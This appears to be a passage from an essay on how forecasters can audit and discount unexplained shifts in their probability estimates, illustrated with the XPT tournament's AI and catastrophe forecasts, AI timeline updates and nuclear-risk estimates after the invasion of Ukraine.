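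She can also test how well the technique works for her. She could pick ten old forecast changes whose reasons she wrote down at the time and has since forgotten, try Focusing on each, and then compare the results with her notes.

### Keep a log of unexplained shifts

A forecaster can't judge how good her unexplained shifts usually are by auditing one of them. She needs to log every unexplained shift on questions that will resolve, recording the old forecast, the new forecast and "none found" as the reason. If she logs only the memorable ones, her shifts will look better than they are.

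When a question resolves, the forecaster subtracts the new forecast's Brier score from the old one's. A positive average means the new forecasts were better. If the average is zero, she should keep about half of each shift, because the old and new forecasts score equally well when the true probability lies halfway between them.

This takes a lot of outcomes. Suppose the new number is exactly right every time and she wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. She needs about 210 shifts if they go from 50% to 68%, and about 1,130 if they go from 5% to 10%.

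She can get an earlier indication from the crowd. If her shifts contain real information, other forecasters should tend to move the same way later, once the evidence becomes public. Suppose the crowd does so after 60% of her shifts, when chance would give 50%. The number of shifts she needs for the same 80% power is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx 194$$

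At one unexplained shift a week, that would take nearly four years. If the true rate were 70%, 47 shifts would be enough, but at 55% she would need 783. These figures assume that the shifts are independent, so twenty shifts from the same gloomy week should count as fewer than twenty.

She should write down her own forecast before recording the crowd's, or she may be measuring her habit of following the crowd. The 50% baseline is wrong for unlikely events, because the crowd's forecast usually drifts down as time passes and nothing happens. For these events, she should check whether the crowd's forecast rises more often after her upward shifts than after her downward ones. The crowd may also have read the same repetitive headlines she did, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an outcome.

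### Two audits of the same shift

Suppose the forecaster writes down 10% in early June. Her list shows no unusual moods or numbers, but she has read many times that amateurs can now build dangerous viruses. Three weeks later she says 9%, so most of the shift has lasted. When she splits the question up, her estimate for engineered pandemics has risen from 2% to 7%, while her estimate for everything else is still 3%.

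That tells her what to search for. She finds the report she read in March and the correction from April, which she had forgotten. The laboratory result that alarmed her was a mistake. With the correction in front of her, she puts engineered pandemics at 2.5% and records a total of 5.5%. (If her estimate had stayed at 7%, that wouldn't have cleared the report, because people often hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.)

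Suppose instead that she says 8% after three weeks. Averaging that with the 10% in log odds gives 8.9%. Every part of the forecast has risen slightly, her arguments for and against seem evenly matched, and she finds no cause for the change.

Her search could have turned up forgotten evidence as well as a bias, so finding nothing makes both less likely. It makes noise more likely, because noise leaves nothing to find, so an empty search doesn't count in the shift's favor. The table uses illustrative probabilities and assumes that her search would uncover half of the biases and half of the real evidence.

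| Cause of the shift | Best forecast if this is the cause | Probability before the search | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit or forgotten evidence | 8.9% (her June average) | 30% | 21% |
| Noise | 7.4% (the average of all three answers) | 40% | 57% |
| Mood, anchor or repetition in June | 5% (her January answer) | 30% | 21% |
| **Forecast, averaged in log odds** | | **7.0%** | **7.1%** |

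Her search found nothing, which raised her forecast by a tenth of a percentage point. Finding nothing in a more thorough search for biases would raise it further, but finding nothing in a search that was better at recovering forgotten evidence would lower it.

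## Unexplained shifts in estimates of catastrophic risk

A forecaster can eventually learn from her log how reliable her unexplained shifts are on elections or ceasefires. She can't do this for global catastrophes, because she will see hardly any outcomes, and the most likely one, no catastrophe, would teach her very little.

In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. If none occurs by then, the Bayes factor in favour of the superforecasters will be 0.979/0.88, or 1.11. The two groups' median estimates for 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%, so getting through 2030 without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. A catastrophe by 2100 would favour the experts by a factor of 5.6.

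Tiny probabilities are also easy to move by accident. The public's median estimate of extinction risk, for example, fell sharply when people answered on a different form. Nobody has had the quick feedback on catastrophic risks that Kahneman and Klein think trained intuition requires. The available evidence comes from shorter-range forecasts and from people who have described how their own minds changed.

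### Four months of argument

According to Rose Hadshar's overview of the tournament's AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the XPT from June to October 2022. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams within their own group, and later debated with the other group. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of biological disasters.

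The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy. For questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good rationales. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the final medians:

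| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

(The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists.)

According to the Institute's review with Avital Morris, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most. The organisers had expected debate to bring the groups together. The AI experts halved their median estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI, but it was still eight times the superforecasters' estimate.

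Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the stalemate would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence as Bayesians. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, which is harder to expose when the answer is decades away. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

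Practical problems may also explain why the tournament didn't change minds. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that replies could take over a week, and one had forgotten the question by then. Half of the experts dropped out. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that arguments about catastrophe can't change minds, though it is better evidence that slow written exchanges between strangers don't change them.

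Two other results are relevant to the forecaster's move from 5% to 10%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may share a sound general belief, such as that governments handle danger badly, or they may just be more pessimistic. Within both groups, those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for low estimates, because superforecasters got their higher scores mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and talk to each other a lot. A high reciprocal score may therefore reflect knowledge of colleagues' views more than knowledge of the risk.

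### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
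| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the rows are independent, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. The rows aren't independent, though, because all four depend on how fast AI improved in the same three years. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the factor is closer to 3.

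Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

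Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-range risk, and this is the result that matters most for catastrophe estimates. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. With only 38 questions, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. People who disagreed about extinction also often made the same predictions for 2024 or 2030, and in those cases the outcome can't show who is right about 2100.

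### A gut that catches up with the head

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a change of mind very like the forecaster's. In 2021 he published a report that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. In a 2023 essay he tried to work out what had gone wrong.

Part of the answer was that his 5% estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if sufficiently advanced AI existed by 2070, which he had given a 65% chance in his report. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

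Carlsmith's wider point is that a forecaster's gut can fail to take account of what she already expects. Suppose she is 80% sure that a coming model will be alarmingly clever. While the model is still an abstraction, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%. Then the model appears, exactly as she predicted, and her gut puts the risk at 50%. If 50% is the right response to the model, her earlier estimate should already have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She learned little from the model's arrival that she hadn't expected, so her alarm shows that she already had information she wasn't using.

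He gives a small example from his own life. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Months later he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though he had never doubted that someone would build such a simulation.

This gives a forecaster a reason to trust some unexplained shifts, because her intuitive sense of the risk may be adjusting to something she accepted intellectually long ago. She can also anticipate such shifts by asking in January how worried she would be if the things she expects by June had already happened, and updating her estimate immediately.

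The argument assumes that the later reaction is the better one. Carlsmith points out that someone who is afraid of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. For AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, though he calls this a judgment. Picturing an event vividly also makes people think it more likely, as it did for the students who imagined a candidate winning an election, so the rehearsal may create the alarm it is meant to predict. Someone who tries it should spend as long picturing the same technology arriving and nothing terrible happening.

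### When a steady drift is reasonable

Gregory Lewis, a forecaster and researcher, argued in 2022 that rational forecasts often move slowly in predictable directions. He was replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had complained about forecasters who moved this way. The complaint reflects the idea that a forecaster who can see which way her estimate is heading should already have moved it there.

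The reflection principle fixes only the average of a forecaster's later credences, so rises and falls need not be equally likely or equally large. In Lewis's example, someone who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election should expect the next piece of news to favour him, because she thinks he is probably winning. Good news might raise her forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but her forecast will rise two times out of three.

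By the same reasoning, a person who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening should usually expect to become less worried. Carlsmith accepts this but describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign a mile ahead telling you the river is safe. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive.

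A forecaster can estimate AI risk by multiplying the probability that someone builds dangerous AI by the probability that it causes a catastrophe if built. If she put these at 50% and 10% in January, her total was 5%, and becoming certain that someone will build it raises the total to 10%. If she was already 80% sure that someone would build it and her total was still 5%, becoming certain raises the total only to 6.25%, and the rest of a rise to 10% needs another source.

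Lopsided possibilities don't excuse going back and forth. Under the 1 in k bound, 5% has at most a one-half chance of ever becoming 10%, and the return to 5% has at most a 90/95 chance. The chance of completing n round trips is therefore at most

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^n\approx 0.47^n$$

Without noise, the probability of three round trips between 5% and 10% is at most 11%, and the probability of five is at most 2.4%. A forecaster whose notes show five such swings therefore has good evidence that her estimates on the catastrophe question itself are noisy, without waiting for any outcome. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that such swings could happen because people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time. If so, each answer draws on a different part of what the forecaster knows, and an average of her answers over several days will use more of it than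 the latest answer does.

Lewis also warns against taking credit when other people move towards your view. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and someone who knows no more than they do says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and in those cases the crowd moves towards her estimate, so she looks far-sighted. But her average Brier score is 0.196, which is worse than the crowd's 0.180.

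### Discounting and the record on AI

Cautious forecasts of AI progress appear to have done badly recently. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, though slightly.

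AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class problem in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on a later panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

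Todd's explanation of his errors is close to a direct test of discounting. In early 2025 he could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which amounts to keeping 50% of the shift. The new trend held. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

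Halving was not a mistake just because keeping everything would have served him better. A person who thinks two trends equally likely minimises her expected squared error by forecasting the midpoint, even though she will be wrong whichever trend holds. His misses, like the XPT's, mostly reflect the single fact that AI sped up. Had it slowed down, the same policy would have made his forecasts too fast on nearly every question.

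Some people who didn't hedge still predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The scenario was still one of the better forecasts. But Todd and the AI Futures Project could cite trends, so their record shows what happened to people who discounted stated evidence, not how a forecaster with only a feeling would have done.

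### Which changes came with reasons

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times in 2026, and readers can separate evidence from judgment in its posts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons for expecting automated coding sooner. Three concerned data on time horizons, the length of software task an AI can complete. The fourth was that Kokotajlo now thought an AI would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because of the "impressiveness" of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

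The fourth reason is close to a gut reaction, but he stated it separately, so a reader can estimate its effect. Kokotajlo expected time horizons to double every four months. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by a little over six months on a simple extrapolation. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so perhaps a third or more of the change rested on how impressive the model seemed.

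In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

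Lifland and colleagues' main reason was evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times, a result their own most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

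Judgment still affects both the models' inputs and the final forecasts, though a sceptic can see which number to dispute. METR's range for the overall speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times, which, with the same 80% share, gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.2 to 2.4 times. In their final forecasts, Lifland and colleagues weigh the models against everything else they believe, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

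The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, measures changes without explaining them. Despite its title, it has no earlier figures for when human-level AI will arrive. The Institute did ask twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

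Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Over nine months in which all participants could follow the same news, 15% raised their answers by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. Some may have learned different things, but noise also produces a lot of movement in both directions. The panel collects written rationales, which totaled 1.7 million words by the time of Murphy and colleagues' paper. But a rationale for today's forecast doesn't necessarily explain why it differs from the last one, so finding out would require asking participants why their forecasts changed.

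### From capability to catastrophe

A forecaster who reads that nearly everyone underestimated AI may feel that her estimate of catastrophe must be too low as well. That doesn't follow. If A means that very advanced AI is built and C means a catastrophe,

$$P(C)=P(A)\,P(C\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(C\mid \text{not }A)$$

Faster progress is evidence about P(A). It says much less about P(C | A), where most of the disagreement lies. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants for the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median went from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The first figure in each pair is for extinction caused by AI and the second for extinction from any cause, so the comparison is rough.)

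The experts' estimate was nine times the superforecasters', and six times when both groups assumed advanced AI. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was lower than the experts' estimate without it. The arguments that Hadshar collected from their teams help explain the difference. Sceptics said that killing people in remote places would be extremely hard and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, a disagreement that a high score in mathematics doesn't resolve.

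Speed could raise or lower P(C | A). It may leave less time to make the systems safe, as Lifland and colleagues fear, or the systems may help with safety research, as some XPT teams argued. A forecaster who wants to raise P(C | A) needs a reason that concerns how dangerous the systems are, as well as how capable.

### Nuclear risk after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave many people a sudden sense that nuclear war was possible. Several forecasters turned that feeling into numerical estimates, which differed widely.

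In March 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear attack on London during the following month. They got about 24 in a million by multiplying four figures: a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, an 18% chance that it would reach London, a 25% chance that a well-informed person would fail to leave in time, and a 78% chance of dying if she stayed. J. Peter Scoblic, an expert on nuclear policy, reviewed the estimate and put the risk roughly ten times higher.

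In October, when Russian threats were at their most alarming, the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at about one in six. He got this figure by multiplying a 30% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, an 80% chance that NATO would then respond with conventional force, and a 70% chance that the conflict would then escalate to global nuclear war.

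Writing down the steps lets other people see where they disagree, but the number at each step can still come from a feeling. If Tegmark had felt 20 percentage points less pessimistic at every step, his estimate would have been 10% × 60% × 50%, or 3%.

The XPT took place in the same months. Its superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, or about 0.06% a year until 2030, 0.07% a year for the next two decades and 0.04% a year after that. So even during the war, their forecasts did not imply that the 2020s were unusually dangerous. The tournament began four months after the invasion, so the war may already have changed their estimates, but measuring that change would require earlier answers to the same questions.

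No nuclear war followed, but that is only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who put the risk at one in six gave a five-in-six chance of no war, so the outcome favors someone who thought the risk negligible by a Bayes factor of only 1.2.

A forecaster can audit an unexplained shift by comparing how much her estimates changed for different periods. A crisis in Ukraine should mostly raise the risk of nuclear war in the next year or two. If her estimate for 2050 to 2100 had risen just as steeply in October 2022, she would have had reason to suspect that fear was raising all her estimates, unless she could explain how the crisis made the distant future more dangerous.

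### Three policies without outcomes

The case for discounting an unexplained shift is stronger for catastrophic risks than for almost any other subject. The forecaster's intuition about these risks is untrained, much of what she reads about them is alarming and repetitive, and her estimates are loose enough that a mood or a stray number can move them a long way. But it is hard to decide what to discount towards, because the same untrained intuition may have produced her January estimate.

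The case for trusting the shift is that people can also be slow to take catastrophe seriously for reasons unrelated to evidence. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, loyalty to a group and fear of losing status hold people back more than respect for their earlier reasoning does, and he would rather they said "oops" and changed their minds. A forecaster who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 5% may need a strong feeling before she changes her estimate. Trusting the shift is most reasonable when she can name an event she had long expected that has now become vivid to her.

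Auditing has an advantage over both because a forecaster can check parts of a catastrophe estimate even though she can't check the whole. Carlsmith discovered that 5% and 65% together implied 8% without needing an outcome. A forecaster can check whether an alarming report was sound, whether her estimates of unrelated risks also rose, and how often she has swung between the same two numbers. She can't learn from an audit whether worry about 2100 that remains unexplained tends to be right.

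### What high stakes change

The fact that billions of lives are at stake isn't evidence that a catastrophe will happen, so it isn't a reason to raise a 5% estimate, even if leaving it there can seem irresponsible. If the forecaster raises her estimate to be on the safe side, a government that then multiplies it by the number of lives at stake will count those lives twice.

The stakes affect how much effort a risk estimate deserves, but not what the estimate should be. Suppose a precaution costs $7 million and would prevent $100 million of damage in a catastrophe, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 7%. A forecaster thinks 5% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, so she reports 7.5%. Buying the precaution on that basis has an expected gain of $0.5 million. A perfect audit would reveal the right figure, and the buyer would go ahead only if it were 10%. This would give a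 50% chance of gaining $3 million, or an expected gain of $1.5 million, so the audit is worth up to $1 million. If every sum were a thousand times larger, the audit would be worth up to $1 billion, but her estimate would still be 7.5%.

If the precaution cost $2 million, it would be worth buying at either 5% or 10%, so the audit would have no value for that decision. A real example comes from the XPT, where superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about AI, but both groups gave it the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce catastrophic risks.

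### Reporting a shift in public

Once a forecaster publishes her estimate, other people may use it as evidence. If ten forecasters each raise their figures after trying the same new model, a reader may count ten pieces of evidence when there is only one. To prevent this, a forecaster can publish the old figure and the new one, the dates, the exact question and the answer format, and say what each part of the change rests on. Log odds make this easy because the parts add up. In this illustration, her raw shift was again 0.75, from 5% to 10%, but she can explain 0.35 of it and decides to keep half of the rest:

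| Basis | Change in log odds | Forecast so far |
|---|---|---|
| January estimate | | 5.0% |
| A report she has checked | +0.25 | 6.3% |
| Other forecasters' median | +0.10 | 7.0% |
| No reason found (half of 0.40 kept) | +0.20 | 8.4% |

She reports 8.4%. A reader who doesn't trust her intuition can use 7.0% instead. A reader who already uses the other forecasters' median can leave out the third row to avoid counting that median twice. If she had instead published 8.4% with a confident essay about engineered viruses, neither reader could make these corrections.

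She has to apply the labels honestly, because it is easy to credit the report with the whole 0.75 after the fact. She should also state the estimate she would have given without seeing anyone else's, and add a note later if the unexplained part fades or she finds its cause. Kokotajlo's remark about how impressive a model was is a good precedent, because readers can disagree with it without rejecting the rest of his update.
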